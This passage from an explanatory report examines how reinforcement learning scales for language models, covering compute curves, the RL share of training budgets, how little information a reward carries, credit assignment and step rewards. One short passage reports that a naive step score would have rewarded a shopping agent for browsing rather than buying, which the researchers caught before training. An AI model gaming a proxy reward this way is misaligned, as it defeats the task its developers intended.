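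Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects and improves existing strategies rather than creating new ones. They count learning to chain more steps together as an improvement, whereas Yuan and colleagues count it as a new skill, so much of the dispute is about what to call the same result. A forecast depends more on whether RL lets a model complete useful tasks that the base model would almost never complete, and the composition experiments suggest that it can.

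### Pretraining and RL measured together in chess

Most of these studies start from a finished base model, so they can't show how its pretraining affected the result. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages. They chose chess because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on moves from human chess games. Next they fine-tuned models to write out possible continuations as a chain of thought before choosing a move. Finally, they trained models with GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. The RL runs covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining.

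Their results fit a joint law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

$R$ is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, and $L$ is its pretraining loss. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at $10^{20}$ FLOP. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero, so $f(L)$ is the score the law predicts. $g(N,T)$ is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

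In the fitted version, $f(L)$ is about $0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$. At the reference amount of RL compute, a model with a loss of 0.50 would score 24%, and one with a loss of 0.48 would score 30%. If the first model gained 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, it would score 19% with a tenth of the reference amount. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds roughly 1.7 points to that gain. More pretraining therefore raises the model's score at a given amount of RL and also makes it improve faster with more RL.

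The law applies only while scores are still rising, since no score can exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues could estimate score ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models. These ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

A developer with a fixed compute budget must decide when to switch from pretraining to RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Under the fitted law, the best share is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. A weak model gains little from RL, so pretraining comes first, but the returns from pretraining eventually shrink. Scores change little near the best split, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend.

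That advice applies to pass@1. When models were allowed 16 attempts, RL added little for the larger ones and sometimes lowered their scores slightly, so extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results.

Shen and colleagues also examined how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. The changes fitted only moderately well with a uniform sharpening of the model's preferences, in which every move it already favoured becomes more probable. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model already favoured. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move. RL eventually made the right move the most probable, but another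 wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

A move with 5% probability isn't really new to the model, which would find it at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row and the chances are independent, a single attempt succeeds about once in 8,000, and 256 attempts would solve the puzzle only 3% of the time. Raising the probability of each move to 50% would make one attempt in eight succeed. Making single steps more likely can therefore look like the discovery of a new ability when only whole tasks are measured, and this effect grows with the length of the task.

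The chess results also show limits to this. RL made the models consider more alternatives at each point but did not make them look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

To see whether the pattern held outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and took 14 versions of it, saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into training. After fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and those with more pretraining improved faster. These results support the pattern, but they can't show how model size affects the law because the experiment used only one size.

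### What each answer means for the routes

If RL only sharpens, its gains on a given base model are limited to the gap between pass@1 and pass@$k$. In Yue and colleagues' table, perfect sharpening would take the model from 10% to about 69% on a single attempt, and further progress would need a better base model. RL on checkable tasks would then extend the pretraining route. It could make transformative AI arrive sooner by making existing abilities usable, but the pace of progress after that would depend on pretraining compute, data and methods.

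Even sharpening alone could matter a great deal, because it makes each step more reliable, and unreliability over many steps was the main weakness of pretraining with light tuning. Outside mathematics and code, people usually can't run 256 attempts and have a program pick out the good one, so an ability that appears once in 256 tries has little practical value until RL makes it common.

If RL builds new skills from old ones, it can take a model beyond the level of its training data. The model can learn solutions that nobody has written down, as long as it knows the parts and sometimes combines them correctly. Progress would then depend more on RL compute and on a supply of problems that get harder as the model improves. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while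 training on the skills alone may not be enough. It therefore recommends using multi-step tasks with checkable results. The view that RL builds new skills from old ones best fits the evidence so far, and it favours the route through RL on checkable tasks, though that route still depends on pretraining.

RL might go further and find strategies whose ingredients are missing from pretraining, as game-playing systems did when they learned from scratch. Learning from experience would need something like this ability. The language-model experiments offer little support for it, and the models that never found the second arithmetic method are evidence against it, at least for short runs on small models.

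### How far the small experiments reach

The largest budget in the chess analysis is $10^{21}$ FLOP, and GPT-4's training took about 20,000 times as much. The law can become much less precise over a jump of only 3.4 times in model size. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without the 680-million-parameter models and then predicted those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller sizes.

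Extending the trend in RL's best share to a model a thousand times larger would give roughly 50%. Leading companies reportedly devote a similar share to RL, but this is weak confirmation because the trend comes from chess, which has 81 tokens and exact checks and requires no general knowledge. The direction of the result is more likely to carry over than the percentage, because better pretraining also made RL more productive in the mathematics model.

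The negative results are also limited by how long the models were trained. Yue and colleagues' table stops at 450 steps, and they left open whether much more RL would make a model surpass its base model. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved results when the model was allowed many attempts in testing. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but Abdulsalam and colleagues would have missed most of the shortcuts they found if they had stopped training early.

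Frontier systems can improve through RL, a stronger base model and more inference compute all at once, so their achievements don't settle the dispute either. A more direct test would compare frontier models with the same pretraining loss but different amounts of RL.

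## How much performance extra reinforcement learning compute buys

RL can apparently build skills that a base model almost never shows, but a forecast also needs to account for how much compute this takes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a large public attempt to measure this. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on RL runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model trained on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, except for 1,000 that the researchers held back to measure its progress.

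### The S-shaped curve

On a logarithmic scale of compute, the model's success rate rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues describe this with the formula

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the RL compute, here in GPU-hours. $R_0$ is the share of attempts that succeed at the start, and $R_C$ is the share that succeed after $C$ GPU-hours. The other three numbers set the shape of the curve:

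- $A$ is the ceiling, the success rate that the run approaches but never passes.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- $B$ is the steepness, which determines how much extra compute it takes to get from the slow start to the ceiling.

The standard run had a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. If we assume, for illustration, that the model started at 30%, the formula gives 42% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 60% after 20,000. Another tenfold increase, to 200,000, would add less than one percentage point.

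To test whether such curves can predict results, Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then trained for another 50,000. The results followed the curve closely, towards a predicted ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data. A developer can therefore tell halfway through a run roughly how much the second half will improve performance. Long-range forecasts require much more extrapolation, because they concern runs thousands of times larger, on different models and problems.

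### What moves the ceiling

The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a run that has reached its ceiling may improve again if the developer changes the setup. In early experiments, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's token probabilities more precisely. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model had been producing slightly different probabilities, which distorted the updates. Changing the loss function, which turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling a lot. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages or average over attempts, mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling.

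They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had about the same ceiling, within the 2-percentage-point margin of error they had estimated from repeated runs. Even the more precise probabilities and the new loss function now mattered mainly for efficiency or stability. Some choices that seem to raise a ceiling may only fix a problem that another choice would also fix.

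Three changes did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL run | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Runs with longer attempts or larger batches improve more slowly at first, so a short experiment would make these choices look like mistakes. If a standard run and a run with longer attempts both start at 30%, the fitted curves put the standard run at 52% after 4,000 GPU-hours and the run with longer attempts at only 34%. The run with longer attempts overtakes the standard run at about 35,000 GPU-hours.

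The larger model gained the most. It passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute, which fits the finding that better pretraining makes RL more productive. All these ceilings apply to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on AIME, the school mathematics competition, also rose, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to establish how far the gains generalize.

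### Dividing a fixed budget

Two developers can spend the same RL compute and get different results. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget in attempts, which is the product

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

of the number of problems in each batch ($B_p$), the attempts at each problem ($n$) and the number of updates to the model ($M$). With 1.6 million attempts and 32 problems per batch, a developer could make 8 attempts at each problem and update the model 6,250 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it only about 98 times.

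In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. For problems that one of these models already solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at large budgets, and 2,048 worked no better. The best number was smaller for problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time. Many attempts in this harder set go to problems the model never solves, so it learns nothing from them. It gains more from frequent updates on the problems it occasionally solves.

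Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total number of attempts per batch fixed. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range, and also found that the supply of problems limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 training problems, more attempts per problem kept helping, up to 512. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting, where the model improved on the training problems but got worse on new ones.

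Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted FLOP instead of attempts to account for model size and the compute used for grading. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same amount of compute allows fewer attempts and updates. For a 3-billion-parameter model graded by simple rules, the best runs used about 72% of their compute for updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning instead, the best share for updates was about 44%, because grading used some of the compute.

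Wilhelm and Kao found no split of RL compute that was best for every model, grader and measure of success. Their evidence for any particular split is thin, because the best runs under different graders scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, and differences that small could easily be chance. But a forecaster who treats RL compute as a single quantity assumes that developers will keep finding good ways to divide it.

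### Ord's comparison with inference compute

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that extra RL improves a model's performance much less than letting it think for longer. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale.

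Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads them as follows:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%, so the slope is about half as steep.
3. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Getting from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take four of them, or 10,000 times more compute.

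The 10,000 figure is a round number. If the score rises 33 points with each hundredfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. At that rate, a 60-point rise would take about 7,400 times more.

Ord also checks the ratio in another way. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. This fits the ratio, since three is roughly the square root of ten. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker support because Ord infers from the pattern itself that GPT-5 had ten times more RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, all three models used the same base model, GPT-4o, so differences in pretraining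 shouldn't explain the gaps.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts whose details outsiders can't check. It also argues that better algorithms can make the RL curve much steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of a standard version of GRPO, the RL algorithm DeepSeek popularized. If OpenAI achieved a similar improvement after o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute would now improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

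Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and their steep curves also flatten early. Even so, the two sets of results differ greatly. Fitting their formula to the end points of OpenAI's o1 and o3 chart, with a start at zero and a ceiling of 100%, gives a steepness of about 0.33, compared with 1.92 for ScaleRL. At ScaleRL's steepness, climbing from 26% to 88% would take five times as much compute, rather than 10,000 times as much. We can't attribute all of that difference to the algorithm, because the models, training problems and tests differed too. But the slope clearly isn't fixed, and Ord's ratio is best read as a description of how OpenAI trained two early reasoning models for one kind of test.

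### A million times more for one GPT generation

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. To work out how much RL would buy a similar gain, Ord uses two older estimates, from 2021 and 2023, that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the chain is

$$10^2 \text{ (pretraining)} \approx 10^3 \text{ (inference)} \approx 10^6 \text{ (RL)}$$

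Matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would therefore take about a million times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess and notes that it fits with how little information a reward carries compared with next-token prediction.

This is the weakest step, because it multiplies two uncertain exchange rates. If the RL slope were twice as steep, the million would become a thousand. The older exchange rate, between training and inference compute, is also doubtful, because one of the estimates behind it comes from board games and both predate reasoning models. Ord himself says that RL taught language models to use long chains of thought productively, which should have made inference compute more effective. If a hundredfold increase in inference now improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the RL figure falls to 10,000 even with Ord's slope.

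AIME scores are also a narrow measure of what RL improves. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some long software tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, and that companies have since put much of their effort into new kinds of task. A mathematics score doesn't show the value of learning to operate a computer, for example.

### What a tenfold increase costs

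RL was a good deal in 2024 and 2025 even on Ord's figures, because companies had spent so little on it. If RL compute starts at a fraction $r$ of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

This table gives the results for several starting points, with pretraining compute set to 1:

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after | Increase in the total |
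|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the cost of training. Ord uses these figures to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. The step improved performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens, which OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay for each time someone used the model. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

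Ord estimated that by November 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat this. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase from the level of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would require replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres and then using five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in performance from increasing RL compute by another 10 or 100 times, after which cheap gains would end.

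This part of the argument doesn't depend on the slope of the curve. Later increases in compute are more worthwhile if the curve is steeper, but they are still expensive.

### How long the inference bill lasts

If RL becomes expensive, the remaining way to turn compute into performance is to let models think for longer. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought. In a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens, and those tokens accounted for much more of the gain than the training did with the length held fixed. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, the extra tokens add to the cost of every question.

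Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, and that buying more inference is often more efficient than buying more RL when a model can already do the task. But it disagrees about how long the high cost will last. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning gets more concise and chips improve. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

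Epoch AI's main example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and tend to be less reliable on other tasks.

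Falling prices weaken Ord's claim of a persistent burden, but they help less at the frontier. The first model able to do a month of research might still be too expensive to use widely for a year or two. AI has to affect the world to be transformative, so a forecast that dates its arrival to the first successful demonstration would leave out that delay.

### What this does to a forecast

Ord (2025) concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the poor returns from RL mean slower progress from compute, which "lengthens timelines". The size of the effect depends heavily on the disputed RL slope. If RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, a millionfold increase would take ten years and a thousandfold increase five. Doubling the slope would therefore shorten the wait for one GPT-sized gain from RL alone by about five years, not counting further improvements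 in algorithms.

The conclusion also rested on the premise that pretraining had stalled, leaving only RL and inference to drive progress. That premise no longer holds. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote for the evaluator METR. Ord's arithmetic is still a reason not to extrapolate the growth in RL from 2024 and 2025, but it is now a much weaker reason to expect AI progress as a whole to slow.

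### The share of training compute spent on RL

Epoch AI predicted the end of rapid RL growth before Ord did. In May 2025, its *How far can reasoning models scale?* noted that OpenAI had released o3 only four months after o1, using ten times as much compute to train it to reason. If such jumps continued every few months, RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

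The forecast required an estimate of how much further RL could grow, and the public evidence was poor. Epoch AI estimated that the RL for DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. Khatri and colleagues, using figures that DeepSeek published later, give only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model trained without worked examples. Epoch AI estimated less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they needed less RL.

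Pretraining had long used most training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining's share at 90% to 99% when officials drafted the EU's AI Act. In June 2025, Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to an equal split but not quite there. An equal split gives RL a much larger share than Shen and colleagues calculated was best for small chess models, though the best share rose with the compute budget.

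The most specific figures since then come from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools and trains its own Composer models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes scaling RL 20 times further than for the model's predecessor, on the same base model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had, and performance on the company's own coding benchmark was still improving at that scale. This is consistent with Ord's slope, on which a twentyfold increase would add about 20 percentage points on a test like AIME.

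Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, further on code and then applying RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during RL. The best score stayed flat or fell in the small experiments where RL only sharpened existing abilities, so its rise here is some evidence that RL at larger scale adds new solutions. Cursor also tested the extra code training on a smaller model and found that versions with lower prediction loss gained more from the same RL run.

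Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total for Composer 2.5, which was released two months later on the same base. Cursor's training therefore used about 3 times as much compute as the base model for Composer 2, and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. Between the two versions, Cursor's training compute grew about 1.9 times and total compute about 1.7 times. Cursor's training already made up most of the total, so the two could no longer grow at very different rates, as Epoch AI had predicted for RL.

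These percentages overstate RL's share because Cursor's training also includes additional pretraining on code. Cursor also started with a ready-made base model and wanted a model specialized in one field. A developer of a general model has to do its own pretraining and may choose a different balance. 80,000 Hours reports that RL uses most of the training compute at the leading companies, which is consistent with Cursor's figures, but the companies publish no breakdown that would confirm it.

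Cursor has taken two steps that let a developer keep scaling RL once it already uses a large share of training compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company gave it 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2 had and made them harder as training went on, so that RL could keep improving it. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, which leaves room for more RL.

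Even a company that has reached an equal split may be able to enlarge its final training runs by taking compute from other work. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, when the company spent $5 billion on it. Much of the rest went to work such as experiments. A company that used the same share for final runs could make them about ten times larger, without buying more chips, by giving them all of its research and development compute. But it could do this only once, and it would have to stop the experiments that help it find better ways to train.

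## Why rewards teach slowly and long tasks cost more

More RL compute allows more attempts, but the model learns very little from each one. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens before a program marks the whole answer right or wrong.

### The information in a pass or fail

The unit of information is the bit. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries, on average,

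$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this comes to exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, so the model needs roughly twelve attempts to get as much information as one attempt at the easier task provides. A success would be worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each expected failure adds almost nothing. A task that the model solves 99% of the time is just as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

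In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimated how much less information a model gets per token from RL than from pretraining. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities takes about 16 bits. A trained model can already partly predict the next token, so late in pretraining each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. In RL, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For frontier agent tasks in 2025, Ord guessed that each attempt took a million output tokens, which would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token.

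Dividing 3 bits by those figures gives losses of 30,000 and 3 million times. Ord summarizes the range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, separately estimates a similar loss, about a thousandfold when attempts run to thousands of tokens. It counts at most 5.3 million bits in the whole training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one for each attempt. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets as many bits from 1.8 million tokens of text, or about fifteen novels.

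All these numbers are ceilings. As Ord points out, a higher ceiling for pretraining doesn't prove that the model learns more from it.

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument. The long wait for each reward was only half the problem, he wrote, because for most of training the reward would carry far less than one bit. Patel compared it with being shown the right answer, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gave that answer probability $p$:

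| Success rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

Patel read scaling laws as implying that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. On that assumption, a model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 would spend most of its training at rates so low that it learns almost nothing from rewards. Pretraining has to get the model past those rates, which would also explain why RL so often seems to bring out abilities that the base model already had.

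The table somewhat understates how much RL learns from a reward. If a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so a reward should teach as much as a correction, yet the two formulas give different values. But with thousands of possible answers, learning that one is wrong rules out only that one, so Patel's point holds.

### What makes a long task expensive

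A longer task uses more tokens but still ends in a single pass-or-fail reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of RL methods, puts a school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that use tools often go through 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns, where a turn is one model output and the response to it.

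It also becomes harder to tell which step earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide credit for a success among the vast number of decisions behind it.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will fail 63% of the time, with about 1.6 mistakes in the average failed attempt. GRPO therefore gives more than 98 correct steps, on average, the same penalty as the mistakes. This evens out over many attempts, because the correct steps also appear in successes, but longer tasks need more attempts. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks*, a summary of a talk by the AI company General Reasoning, lists noisier updates from longer attempts among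 the main obstacles to this kind of training.

When an agent fails a task, there may be no bad step to find. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can fail because it left something out or explored unproductively, whereas a failed mathematical derivation usually contains an identifiable error.

Long tasks also delay learning, because even if a developer runs thousands of attempts side by side, the model can't learn from an attempt until its result arrives. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the example of choosing a research direction, where feedback can take months. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to encounter failures in real conditions before they can learn from them. Developers must wait for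 those failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

### A ten-minute task and a three-day task

The table compares two tasks by how long the model itself takes to finish them. It assumes that the model writes 50 tokens per second throughout, takes a turn every 2,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. It also assumes that the developer updates the model once after each batch of parallel attempts, and that training lasts nine months. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train longer than that.

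| | Ten minutes | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 30,000 | 13 million |
| Bits per million tokens | 33 | 0.08 |
| Turns that share one reward | 15 | 6,500 |
| Tokens for 100,000 attempts | 3 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Successive updates in nine months | 39,000 | 90 |

R1-Zero's training used 10,400 updates, which would take 72 days at one every ten minutes and 85 years at one every three days. A developer could start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the results would come from an outdated version of the model, and RL on language models is very sensitive to such mismatches.

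The tokens and time needed for each attempt don't always rise together. If the model writes for ten minutes and then waits three days for a laboratory result, each attempt still uses only 30,000 tokens, but training is still limited to 90 updates, and faster chips wouldn't help. A job that takes a person three working days at a computer uses more tokens but takes the model much less time. At 10,000 tokens for each hour of human thought, the rate that 80,000 Hours uses, the model needs 240,000 tokens and finishes in 80 minutes, which leaves room for about 4,900 updates.

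A long time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a long wait for feedback. In programming, a model can often do days of human work in an hour or two and test the result immediately. Waiting is a much bigger obstacle in biology, management or running a business. Some compute-based forecasts use a related quantity, the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process per useful piece of feedback.

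### Scoring intermediate steps

One remedy is to score each step as well as the final result. If a task has 50 steps, judging each one yes or no could provide up to 50 bits and would also show where the attempt went wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) scores each step by adding the average of several separate judgements of that step to the final outcome.

Fan and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two text environments, one for household chores and one for online shopping. At the start, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups of household tasks and in 14 of 16 groups of shopping tasks, so the outcomes gave no information about how to do those tasks. The researchers used a general-purpose model to score whether each step had made progress, then scaled the score and added it to the advantage. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on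 the chores and from 59% to 72% on the shopping. The scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run.

The gains were much smaller, 5.5 and 2.1 percentage points, when Fan and colleagues added the scores to a method that already estimated each step's value from attempts passing through the same situations. In the shopping task, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong thing, so buying received low scores and searching received high ones. Using those scores directly as rewards would have trained the agent to browse and rarely buy. They noticed this before training and compared each action only with others of the same kind.

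There is less evidence from larger models and more realistic work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software tasks. With rewards only for the outcome, the model improved for 15 updates but was back near its starting level by the 20th. With step rewards that a program could check, it kept improving through all 30, though that is a very short run. Step rewards are only useful if the scores are accurate, and *RLVP* (2026) warns that most learned step scores are fragile once a model trains hard against them, and that crude ones can lower performance.

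### Ordering tasks by difficulty

A developer can also keep the success rate near 50% by starting with easier tasks and moving to harder ones as the model improves. This raises the information in each result towards the one-bit maximum. Each attempt yields twelve times as much information at a 50% success rate as at 1%, but raising the rate doesn't shorten the attempts or identify the useful steps.

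Game-playing systems get this ordering automatically when they play against copies of themselves, since an equally strong opponent keeps the odds about even. Language-model developers have to arrange it themselves. Olmo 3's developers dropped problems that were too easy, and Cursor made its tasks harder as Composer 2.5 improved, but neither example shows how much the ordering contributed. Cai and colleagues got large gains by training on problems at the edge of a model's ability, but they also supplied some teacher-written solutions.

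If a model almost never succeeds at any version of a task, ordering the versions by difficulty doesn't help. Developers then use mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on examples of the behaviour they want. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), mid-training has become important because ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent at work. Mid-training raises the success rate enough for rewards to become informative.

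Developers can't drop easy tasks from training, either. Ord notes that many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and a model may have to practise tasks it already does well to reach that level. Its remaining failures are rare, so training on them is slow.

### Token-by-token judgement from a stronger model

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt and a stronger teacher model grades every token. The score for token $x_t$ is

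$$r_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to the token after everything written before it. If the student gave a token 80% and the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is −2.1, which makes the token less likely next time. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Here the coach grades every move.

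In one of its examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from what came before.

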